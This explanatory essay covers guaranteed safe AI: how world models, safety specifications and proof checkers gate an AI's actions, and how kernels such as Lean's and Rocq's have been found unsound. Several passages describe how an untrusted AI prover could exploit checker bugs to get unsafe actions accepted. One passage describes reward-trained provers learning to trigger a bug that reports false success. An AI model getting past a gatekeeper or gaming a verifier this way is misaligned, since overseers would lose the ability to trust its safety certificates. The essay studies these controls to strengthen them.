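# Who would build, audit and trust the verifiers and world models behind guaranteed safe AI

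## What has to be trusted in a guaranteed safe AI system?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling powerful AI systems by mathematical proof. Under these proposals, an AI may act only after a separate mechanism has shown that the action meets a written safety standard, to within a stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and several of them had been working separately on similar schemes.

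Guaranteed safe AI borrows the technique of formal verification. Verifying a sorting program means proving that it sorts every possible list, while testing it on a thousand lists shows only that it sorted those. AI developers mostly rely on tests, and the paper argues that tests miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day. The paper presents civil engineering as a model for AI to follow. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

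### The three parts

Theorems are about mathematical objects, so proving that an AI won't cause harm requires a mathematical description of how its outputs affect its surroundings. This description is called the world model. It takes a situation and a proposed action and returns what could happen next. It expresses some of the uncertainty as probabilities, and for the rest it can give a range of possibilities without assigning them probabilities.

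The safety specification is a precise statement, in terms of the world model, of which outcomes are acceptable and with what probability. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British research programme, gives a sample that amounts to this:

P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would have escaped it had the AI done nothing) < 1/10,000

Even this one line depends on judgments that can't be derived mathematically, because people have to pick the number and decide that "the AI does nothing" is the right comparison.

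The verifier is the system that establishes whether the AI, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model. In the strict version, a prover searches for a proof. The search can take enormous effort, and the prover may itself be a large, untrusted AI. It records the proof in a proof certificate, a file detailed enough for a small program, the checker, to test the proof without repeating the search. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, checking a proof is so much easier than finding one that a few hundred lines of code can do it. A gatekeeper then lets the AI's output take effect only if the check succeeds.

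The paper defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if it comes with a numerical assurance of safety based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The specification must encode the risks that society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must supply a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect of the AI and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

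An appendix formally defines a guaranteed safe system as a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩. The policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model m maps each state and action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if V(π, m) falls in a permitted range. The tuple does not include the real world itself, which causes most of the difficulties discussed below.

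The definition is also looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests, because it admits an estimate that converges on the right answer only as computing time grows. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof concise enough for people to read and check), and counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong. It grades world models on a separate scale, from no world model, through opaque learned simulators, to models that human experts have fully audited and models with a proven link to the laws of physics.

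### A power grid as an example

The grid described below is far simpler than any real one, and its numbers are invented, but grids are a natural choice for an example. ARIA (2024), the British agency that funds the research programme, put the cost of balancing Britain's grid over 2022/3 at £7 billion. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on AI agents for the grid, argues that operators will not adopt one promising method, in which many AI agents learn to coordinate, because it lacks safety guarantees.

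Suppose a town draws its power over a single line with a limit of 100 megawatts. The town also has solar panels and a large battery, and every half hour an AI proposes how much power the battery should release. The load on the line is then:

line load = demand − solar output − battery output

The world model consists of this equation and two assumptions. The first is that the probability of demand exceeding 110 megawatts in any half hour is at most 1 in 20,000. The second is that solar output is between 0 and 20 megawatts, but the model doesn't specify where in that range. The specification requires that the probability of the line exceeding its limit in any half hour is at most 1 in 10,000.

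The AI proposes drawing 15 megawatts from the battery and attaches a proof. In the worst case, the panels produce nothing and demand is 110 megawatts, so the line carries 110 − 0 − 15 = 95 megawatts. Only demand above 110 could overload the line, and the model puts the probability of that at 1 in 20,000 or less, which is within the bound. The checker accepts the certificate, and the gatekeeper passes the plan to the battery.

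If the AI had proposed 5 megawatts, the worst-case load on the line would have been 105 megawatts. No valid proof would exist for that plan, so the gatekeeper would reject it. If the plan had run on a sunny afternoon, with the panels giving 10 megawatts, the line would have carried at most 95 megawatts and nobody would have noticed a problem.

So the gatekeeper refuses some plans that would have been safe. This is unavoidable when the plans are arbitrary programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm standing between an AI and a computer can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without blocking any others. But a battery setting is only a number, and here the unnecessary refusals come from the crude solar range, so a better forecast would let more plans through.

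Refusing a plan does not by itself keep the town safe, since the battery still has to do something. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, and they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In the town, the backup might be a fixed rule, such as releasing 20 megawatts whenever no plan passes.

### What the guarantee depends on

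The guarantee for the 15-megawatt plan is that the probability of an overload in that half hour is at most 1 in 10,000 if the model over-approximates the grid, the specification captures what people meant, the checker is sound, and the system in the proof is the system that is running. Each of these conditions is an item in the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold and that no other part of the system checks. The AI that proposes the plan and the prover are both outside the trusted base, because a sound checker will reject an invalid proof from any source.

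**The world model** has to be a sound over-approximation, which means it allows at least everything the real system can do, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model which puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and that the proof needs accuracy. But the model must not leave out anything that happens. Suppose a data centre opens in the town and demand now regularly reaches 120 megawatts, while the line can carry only 105. If the model leaves out that demand, every step of the proof is still correct, but the proof no longer shows that the real system is safe.

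Small errors also add up over time. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a plan provably meets its specification in the model over n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the plan should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a one-day plan with 48 half-hour steps and a model that is wrong one time in a thousand, this minimum probability is about 95 percent.

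The paper therefore proposes a monitor that compares the model's predictions with incoming data and switches to the backup when they diverge. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop where the paper took shape, objected in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that monitoring would be pointless if one believed in the guarantee. This seems wrong for a conditional guarantee, since the monitor checks whether the condition holds. Hatfield-Dodds also objected that nobody will manage to build over-approximations that are both sound and tight enough to be useful, which is harder to dismiss. How serious this problem is depends on the domain, and Ammann limits the claim to areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids, and excludes chatbots.

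**The specification.** The town's specification covers only the line, so a plan to disconnect half the town would satisfy it. So would a plan that empties the battery now and leaves nothing for the evening peak, because the specification covers only the next half hour. Ammann's reply to the critics describes a design that deals with the battery problem, in which the gatekeeper also checks that after each action the backup could still return the system to safety, but someone has to think of requiring that check.

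The limit of one in 10,000 per half hour deserves the same suspicion. It is less strict than it sounds, because a year has 17,520 half hours, so a grid that just met the specification would overload its line nearly twice a year on average. Formal verification has long had this gap between what is specified and what people want. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with some of the strongest proofs of any software in use, warn that users may expect behaviour the proved properties do not capture.

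**The checker** must be sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false claim. If it has a flaw, the 5-megawatt plan can come with a certificate that passes, and no later step will catch the error. An ordinary bug might go unnoticed for years because no proof written in good faith triggers it. A prover that tries millions of candidate proofs and keeps whatever the checker accepts is much more likely to trigger it.

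The relying party has to trust that **the running system** matches the one described in the proof. Andrew Dickson, whose criticism Ammann quotes, asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the machine in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Mismatches can also have more ordinary causes. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns seL4 users that downloading the software does not give them a verified copy, because the proofs cover only some of its configurations. In the town, a technician might install new battery software after the engineers wrote the model, or give the AI a maintenance connection that bypasses the gatekeeper. Ammann proposes tying certificates to systems cryptographically and using tamper-resistant hardware. That would help, but it adds the hardware maker to the trusted base.

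Real inventories are longer than four items. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes hardware that works as the formal model predicts, certain low-level code and the code that starts the machine. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent inside a verified boundary. It lists the policy at the boundary, the definitions that link the concrete system to its abstract model, the verification software and its compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every real effect passes through the interface the model describes. The list does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. For the town, the list would also have to include the meters and the backup rule.

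As AI systems take over the search for proofs, the parts that still need trust are increasingly those people have to read and judge. In *Safeguarded AI*, the British programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann expects the trust base to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

### Building, auditing and relying

Discussions of trust in these systems often fail to distinguish between who builds a component, who audits it and who relies on it. The builder of the town's world model is whoever writes it, which could be the grid operator's engineers, a software firm or an AI. An auditor examines the work and vouches for it. A relying party acts on the guarantee without having produced it, such as an insurer, a regulator or the hospital at the far end of the line, which will never see a certificate.

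Keeping the questions separate makes some bad answers easier to spot. If a model is open for anyone to inspect, that doesn't show that anyone has audited it. If the vendor that built a model also vouches for it, that doesn't give the hospital a second opinion, even if the vendor is honest.

The answers also differ between components. A logician can audit the checker without knowing anything about electricity, and a grid engineer who can't read a proof can still see that a ceiling of 110 megawatts is too low. Neither has any special standing to decide that the town should accept two overloads a year. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, treats the specification and the acceptable level of risk as things to be decided collectively, which a single research team should not settle by guessing that a system is "safe enough".

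Dalrymple and colleagues claim that their approach makes this kind of outside oversight easier. They point out that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind their safety cases, so the regulator and the public can challenge those assumptions. Guaranteed safe AI would allow the same scrutiny of AI. The town example partly supports this. Anyone can read the 110-megawatt ceiling in the model, and a local planner who knows about the data centre can object to it. With an opaque controller that had learned from past demand, the planner would have no stated assumption to object to. But stating assumptions helps less with what the model omits. If the engineers left out voltage, the model contains nothing about voltage to challenge, and readers will notice the omission only if they already know that voltage matters.

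The paper also suggests that certificates could support agreements between parties with little trust in each other, much as the ability to verify nuclear activities has supported arms treaties. It gives little detail about the institutions this would require, describing its focus as primarily technical and referring readers elsewhere for the political side. It calls for collective deliberation to set the risk criteria but does not specify who would convene it, and it describes the certificates as auditable without naming an auditor or specifying who would be responsible for a bad audit. Two years later, Ammann still listed among the open problems how a regulator could accept a vendor's proof and know that it applied to the vendor's actual system, and which institutions could keep the arrangement accountable once it was in use.

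## How small can the trusted part of a verifier be?

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people can rely on proofs from an AI they don't understand, because even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem and checking a proof takes little computation. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it follows the recipient's rules, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program or the proof.

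Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is much harder to find than to recognise. On their scale of verifiers, levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised trials to tools that use the AI's internal states to search for inputs that make it fail. At levels 6 and 7, the tests would eventually cover every possible input if they ran forever, and level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure (relative to the world model) is never higher than the stated one. At level 10, people could also read the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 enough even for a dangerous AI when there is a formal proof, since people then have to understand only the checker, which is a few hundred lines of code.

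### A proof checked by hand

Many safety questions ask whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. For example, an engineer in the town with the battery might ask whether any demand up to 110 megawatts, combined with any solar output in the model's range, would overload the line. Programs called SAT solvers answer such questions when every variable is either true or false. If the conditions can all hold, the solver can print values for the variables, and anyone can check them. If they can't, which is usually the reassuring answer, there are no values to check, so the solver has to supply a certificate instead. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that many security analyses depend on answers of this second kind, such as "no attack path exists".

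Philipp gives an example with two variables and four conditions, which logicians call clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate has two steps. Each step adds a clause and gives a hint, which is a list of the earlier clauses that justify it:

5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

The empty clause offers no way of being true, so deriving it shows that the original clauses contradict one another.

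To check step 5, the checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, but clause 2 requires x to be true or y to be false. This contradiction means x must be true, so the checker accepts clause 5. For step 6, clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then makes y true, which violates clause 4 because it requires at least one of them to be false. The checker therefore accepts the empty clause, which completes the refutation.

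The checker never had to decide what to try next. An older certificate format leaves out the hints, so its checkers have to search for the relevant clauses at every step, which takes more code. One could try all four combinations of true and false for two variables, but a hundred variables have about 10³⁰ combinations. Even then, the checker handles each step of a hinted proof by looking up the listed clauses in order.

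Suppose clause 4 is missing and a faulty or dishonest prover still claims a contradiction. It can add step 5 as before, but no hint can justify step 6, because clauses 1, 2, 3 and 5 all hold when x and y are both true. The checker will therefore reject any supposed proof of the contradiction. It may also reject a correct proof that has a mistake in its hints, which wastes the proof but doesn't endanger anyone.

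However, checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof. Some contradictions that are easy to state have no short proof of this kind, and a simple checker doesn't help if the proof is too long to write down.

### What a few hundred lines leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues support the figure of a few hundred lines by citing the work of Norman Megill, who created the proof language Metamath in 1990. A Metamath checker does little more than substitute expressions for the variables in an earlier statement and compare the result with what the proof needs. According to Metamath's website, over a dozen such checkers exist, and they make no logical inferences of their own.

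So the figure is realistic, but Metamath's checkers stay this small partly by omitting some checks, as Carneiro (2019) explains in *Metamath Zero*. They treat a formula as a string of symbols and don't test whether it has only one reading. For example, "false implies false implies false" is true if it means "false implies (false implies false)" but false if it means "(false implies false) implies false". In a language that allowed both readings, someone could prove the true one, use it as the false one, and then prove anything. Metamath's main library uses brackets to prevent this ambiguity, but the checker doesn't confirm that they do.

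Definitions are a more serious gap for guaranteed safe AI. In Metamath a new definition is a new axiom, so anyone who can add definitions can also add false assumptions. An AI prover working on a long proof will need definitions of its own. Separate tools can check that definitions are harmless, but those tools become part of the trusted base.

Carneiro designed a successor, Metamath Zero, to close both gaps. It splits the work into two files. People read the specification file, which contains the axioms, the result, and the definitions needed to state it. The proof file can add definitions and intermediate theorems but no axioms, and the checker treats it as potentially malicious input. A checker for this format verified a translation of Metamath's main library, with more than 34,000 proofs, in about a fifth of a second. Such speed would matter for a gatekeeper that must check every action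 before it takes effect. Storing old results is a poor substitute for speed because the storage system would then need to be trustworthy too.

*Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026) describes new software for teaching logic that reuses this design. Its developers add a logical system by writing a file of symbols and axioms, without changing the trusted code. This keeps the checker small, but an error in the file would do as much damage as an error in the code.

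Carneiro calculates that removing the theorems from Metamath's main library and keeping the definitions would cut the formal content a person has to read by more than 99 percent. A reader interested in a single theorem needs even less. For example, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem requires definitions of whole numbers and powers, but none of the advanced mathematics in its proof. Carneiro estimates that even in extreme cases, the axioms, definitions and statement would fit in a few thousand lines.

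This is good news for mathematics, though a few thousand lines is already several times the length of the smallest checkers. The statement of a safety proof is harder to check because it refers to the world model, and somebody has to read all of that model, or at least every part the conclusion depends on.

### Kernels

Most people who write machine-checked proofs use a proof assistant, a large program with an editor, libraries and tools that search for parts of the proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which reports on a proof about a cryptographic system, explains that proof assistants confine trust to the kernel, the part that checks every proof. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Users of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can also export a proof and check it with a program they wrote themselves, according to Lean's chief architect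 (de Moura, *Verified Collaboration*, 2025).

A kernel's size is a fair measure of the trusted base only if nothing can bypass the kernel or interfere with it. Carneiro warns that when a kernel written in C++ shares a process with other code, a memory error anywhere in that process can corrupt the kernel. Metamath Zero therefore runs its checker as a separate process and relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory.

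Lean has a different loophole, which comes from letting users extend the system with their own programs. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that a malicious or faulty extension can add a statement to the list of established facts without the kernel checking it. Running the finished files through the kernel again in a separate pass catches this. Someone relying on the proof who sees only that Lean reported no errors doesn't know whether anyone ran that second pass.

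Kernels also tend to grow. Lean's current version added fast arithmetic on large numbers and support for more complicated data types, and these changes introduced some soundness bugs.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A checker is a program, so people can try to prove that it works. Several projects have done so, and their proofs differ in how many of the layers beneath the checker they cover.

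Jared Davis's 2009 thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*, describes Milawa, a system of eleven proof checkers of increasing power. Level 1 accepts only the most basic steps of logic, and its code is simple enough for people to judge by reading. Each higher level accepts new kinds of steps, so proofs become shorter and easier to write. Level 11 resembles a simplified version of a working theorem prover.

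To justify Level 11, Davis had to show that whenever it accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of that statement exists. Davis used Level 11 to find the proofs, without trusting it, and then used a program to translate them into lower-level proofs. This produced a Level 1 proof that Level 2 is faithful to Level 1, a Level 2 proof that Level 3 is, and so on, so anyone who trusts Level 1 can trust Level 11. Working one level at a time kept the proofs to a manageable size.

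Trusting Milawa still depends on people having judged Level 1 and its logic correctly. Trusting the original version also depended on the correctness of the Lisp system it ran on. Magnus Myreen later helped remove much of that dependence by building a Lisp system that was proved correct down to its machine code.

Candle's correctness proof covered machine code from the start. Candle is a copy of HOL Light, a proof assistant with a small kernel, and it runs on CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has its own correctness proof. *Candle* (2025) proves that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic HOL Light uses.

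The developers checked this theorem in another proof assistant, HOL4, so anyone who relies on Candle because of the theorem also relies on HOL4 and on a mathematical description of the processor. The theorem covers what Candle sends to one special output channel. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* says users can change where this output goes by editing a C function, so the output passes through ordinary C code before it reaches the screen.

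That last stretch can matter, as Philipp discovered in a project where AI agents write the checkers. Philipp's team planted errors in a checker for hinted proofs like the one above. One altered version, with the accepting and rejecting exits swapped, still passed formal verification but printed "verified" every time it rejected a proof. The team then extended the proof to cover the choice of exit. Users still have to trust the code that prints the words and the programs that read the input files, and the project lists both in a public inventory of its trusted parts.

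Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean written in Lean. When Carneiro presented it in 2024, it could already check all of Lean's main mathematical library, taking 59 minutes compared with 45 for the original kernel. The proof that it follows Lean's rules was far from complete and relied on several conjectures about those rules, including that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro had published a proof of that conjecture in 2019 but later found a mistake in it. The argument that Lean's logic is consistent still holds because it can avoid the flawed proof, but proving the checker correct does require some form of the conjectures. Lean4Lean also follows the original kernel's code closely, so a proof about it is good evidence about the original, but the two share most of their oddities.

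Metamath Zero has the most ambitious goal, a checker that verifies the exact bytes of its own program. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (Carneiro, 2019) states that goal using a mathematical description of the small subset of Intel processor instructions that such a program needs. The theorem has been stated but not yet proved, and in July 2026 the MM0 project's *Metamath Zero* page still listed the proof as coming "eventually". Even with a finished proof, users would still have to assume that the processor matches the description, that Linux loads the program properly, and that the screen shows the specification faithfully.

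Even a checker that rejects everything would satisfy the theorem, because it would never accept a false claim. Users have to run a checker on real proofs to find out whether it is useful.

### Why a checker cannot settle its own soundness

A checker can't establish its own soundness by accepting a proof of it, because a broken checker might accept a bad proof of the same claim. A program that accepts everything certainly would. Carneiro's 2022 thesis, also called *Metamath Zero*, compares a checker vouching for itself to a suspect insisting on their own honesty.

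Carneiro still thinks the exercise is worthwhile when people also read the code, since people and programs make different mistakes. A reader may lose concentration halfway through, and a program can't detect that it was given the wrong question. But reading works less well as the code gets longer, and it is the only part of the process that doesn't depend on another checker. This is the best argument for a small checker, even when a larger one comes with a proof.

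Even a flawless program could rely on bad axioms. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if its axioms include enough arithmetic and a computer could list them. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent. So if a theory of this kind did prove its own consistency, that would show it to be inconsistent.

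Carneiro disagrees with people who conclude that a self-verifying checker is pointless. He argues that Gödel's theorem is a technical obstacle, and that a suitably modified statement gets around it. The theorem planned for Metamath Zero claims only that whatever the checker accepts follows from the axioms. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a theory from proving this fact about a program, but the theory can't prove that its axioms never lead to a falsehood. Carneiro's argument seems right, but people still need some other reason to accept the axioms.

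One option is to justify them in a stronger theory. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is consistent. These are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. The stronger set theory can't prove its own consistency either, so the same question arises for it.

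Consistency isn't enough to make a theory's proofs trustworthy, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) point out in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If standard set theory is consistent, it stays consistent when the false axiom "standard set theory is inconsistent" is added, but a proof in the new theory would give little reason to believe its conclusion. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove a stronger result, that Lean's logic and a different extension of standard set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic. This is a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, and it can also express most everyday mathematics of real numbers. Someone who accepts that extension can therefore accept what Lean's logic proves in this language. The result doesn't show that the Lean program implements the logic correctly.

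Carneiro worries much more about errors in the program than about errors in the logic, and for safety proofs this is surely the right priority. Logicians have studied the standard theories for about a century, whereas compilers and operating systems often have bugs.

### From source code to running program

Even perfect source code doesn't guarantee what a computer will do, because computers run the compiler's output. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how badly this can go wrong.

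Thompson's attack begins with a change to a compiler that makes it insert code into the login program to accept a secret password. A second change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then restores the original source code. Anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will then find nothing wrong, but recompiling both with the altered compiler reproduces the attack.

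The same trick would work against a proof checker. A few hundred lines of correct code could turn into a program that accepts any certificate containing a certain string.

David A. Wheeler developed a partial answer called diverse double-compiling, in a 2005 paper and a 2009 thesis. Suppose we suspect compiler A and have its source code. We take an unrelated compiler, T, and proceed as follows:

1. Use T to compile A's source code. The result, B, should behave like A, although its bytes will differ because T generates code differently.
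2. Use B to compile A's source code again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with the A we started with, byte for byte.

If A was produced by compiling its own source code with itself, without tampering, A and C should be identical. If A contains Thompson's attack and T doesn't, A and C will differ.

The test needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. T has to compile this source code correctly and must not carry the same attack, but it doesn't have to be a good compiler or even an entirely trustworthy one. Most importantly, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source code to see whether it contains an attack.

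A proof about machine code, like Candle's, avoids some of this trouble because it applies to the bytes that run, whichever compiler produced them. But the processor could be faulty or malicious too. Carneiro considered extending Metamath Zero's proof to the chip's logic gates, or even to its manufacture, but stopped at the published instruction set so that far more people could check the proof. A proof about one chip design doesn't help people with a different chip, and the designs of most consumer chips are secret. For a guarantee that strangers are supposed to rely on, a proof that many people can check is probably better than a deeper one that only the chip's manufacturer could check.

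### Proofs and the world

All these methods help establish that a conclusion follows from its axioms, definitions and assumptions, but none of them tests the assumptions against the world. Even a checker with a complete correctness proof would still accept the town's 15-megawatt plan after the data centre opened. Tegmark and Omohundro are correct that no AI can prove a false theorem, but the limit on demand was an assumption somebody wrote into the model, not a theorem.

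## How have verifiers failed?

Several proof checkers in everyday use have turned out to be unsound. People found more cases in 2026, most with the help of AI. Separately, some proofs have been valid even though the world model they relied on was wrong.

Someone who gets a checker to accept one falsehood can usually prove any statement, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a checker accepts that 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by 105 gives 0 = 105, so a prover in the town with the battery could "show" that a line carrying 105 megawatts carries nothing. Researchers usually demonstrate such a fault by proving "False", a statement that is false by definition. Faults differ mainly in how hard they are to trigger and whether a further check catches them.

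### Kernels

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 expert tips and had it try to prove a falsehood in two proof assistants, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). Claude found seven ways to do so in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. But the tips for Rocq were more precise, so the result is only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sounder. In July, a way to prove a falsehood was found in Lean's kernel too.

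VulnCheck's security advisory *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* names Stérin as one of two people who discovered a fault in Rocq's guard checker. This part of the kernel makes sure that recursive definitions, which refer to themselves, eventually finish. Without it, someone could define a number x as "x + 1". Working out x would take forever, but if the kernel accepted it as an ordinary number, subtracting x from both sides of x = x + 1 would give 0 = 1.

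Rocq's guard checker missed one pattern in which several definitions call each other. Version 8.20 introduced the fault in 2024, and it remained until version 9.2.0 came out on 30 March 2026 (Rocq, 2026). Rocq had already fixed several other inconsistencies in the guard checker in September 2025, according to its changelog.

Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July (Lean, 2026). The kernel accepted one kind of definition without checking that the definition had introduced all of its variables. A malicious program could use this to get any theorem accepted, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have cruder ways to cheat. For proofs that might be dishonest, Lean's developers recommend a separate tool, Comparator, which the bug didn't affect.

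Lean's August release notes list five definite soundness bugs, including Hulin's. Two of the others got past Comparator when people used it without an independent checker. One of those two had allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find and report three more ways to prove False. Lean's September release fixed all three, two of which were bugs in the kernel itself. In one kernel bug, the result of an equality test could depend on which tests had run before it. A direct test of whether A equals C could fail, but the same test would succeed if the kernel had already confirmed that A equals B and B equals C. The test was cautious and sometimes missed true equalities, so neither result was absurd, but other parts of the kernel relied on getting the same result each time. An OpenAI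 agent turned this inconsistency into two different exploits. In the other bug, when the kernel couldn't classify an expression, it skipped a safety check instead of rejecting the expression.

Soundness bugs are much older than AI provers. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, published a count of historical errors in proof assistants in January 2026. In July, Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems, and that another could turn up the next day. Coq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs that goes back to version 8.0. Carneiro found a soundness bug while trying to prove a Lean checker correct, and that proof is still unfinished.

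Many of these faults involve data types, recursion or shortcuts for speed, and few involve the basic rules of logic. This supports the case for small kernels. HOL Light, the system that Candle copies, keeps data types out of its kernel and builds them from simpler principles. A mistake in the code that builds them might block a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains what such bugs mean for a proof that an AI is safe. In logic, a Π₁ statement asserts that something never happens, in a form that a computer could test case by case. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of successful tests can prove it. "This AI never takes a forbidden action" and "this kernel never accepts a proof of False" are both Π₁ statements. A Σ₁ statement asserts that something exists, such as a proof, and a single example establishes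 it.

A certificate settles the Σ₁ question of whether a proof exists, but anyone who infers from it that the AI is safe also relies on an unproved Π₁ claim about the kernel. The paper concludes that a safety proof doesn't remove the need to rely on such claims. Trusting the kernel rather than the AI still seems worthwhile when the kernel is a few thousand lines of readable code and the AI is an enormous neural network that nobody can read.

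### The software around the kernel

Even a correct kernel depends on the software that runs it. Kiran Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an experiment on lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved its central parts correct in Lean. One of their main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data.

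Gopinathan had Claude attack the program in April, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. The fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times in about 19 hours.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, described it as one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed. But the fuzzers found two faults elsewhere. One was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a false size could make the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a specification for that code or verified it.

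The second fault was in Lean's runtime, which manages memory for compiled Lean programs. A size calculation could overflow and leave a program with far too little memory for its data. When Gopinathan wrote about the error, it affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was still pending.

Gopinathan compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof. Random testing found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation steps. Both results are good evidence that verification works on the code it covers, and they show why a certificate has to specify exactly which code was verified.

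Lean's official kernel depends on the Lean runtime, so errors in the runtime can also undermine proofs. The third of Selsam's faults was in the runtime's reference counter, which tracks how many parts of a program are using each object. The counter could overflow and corrupt the object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, this could lead to a proof of False.

Lean's developers fixed the counter on 21 August. They also stopped supporting older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's own portable Linux releases had been using one of those versions. GMP was part of the trusted base, though its developers were probably not thinking about proof assistants when they wrote it.

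In September the security firm Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million lines. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the firm found the fault behind it while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code-review skill. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. Proofs used a logical definition and running programs used compiled code, and the two gave different answers for certain extreme inputs. A proof that used both could therefore reach a contradiction.

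The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days.

The proof relied on native_decide, a Lean feature that runs compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. This means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's kernel, which was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included the extra axiom. A careful reader could have spotted the problem, but someone who looked only at the blue check marks would have thought the theorem was proved.

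*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a paper about tests of AI provers, reports that bugs in compiled code had already produced proofs of False through native_decide. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, another bug let a proof command report success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. It also suppressed the usual warning that part of the proof was missing. The paper recommends using the strictest available checks when training AI provers by reward. Otherwise, a model rewarded whenever Lean reports success may learn to trigger the bug.

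### Solvers and neural-network verifiers

Many verification tools have no kernel. They turn a safety question into conditions and pass them to an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but can also handle arithmetic, text and other kinds of data. If the solver reports that no case violates the specification, and the tool accepts this without a certificate, the whole solver becomes part of the trusted base. Z3, a popular solver from Microsoft, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

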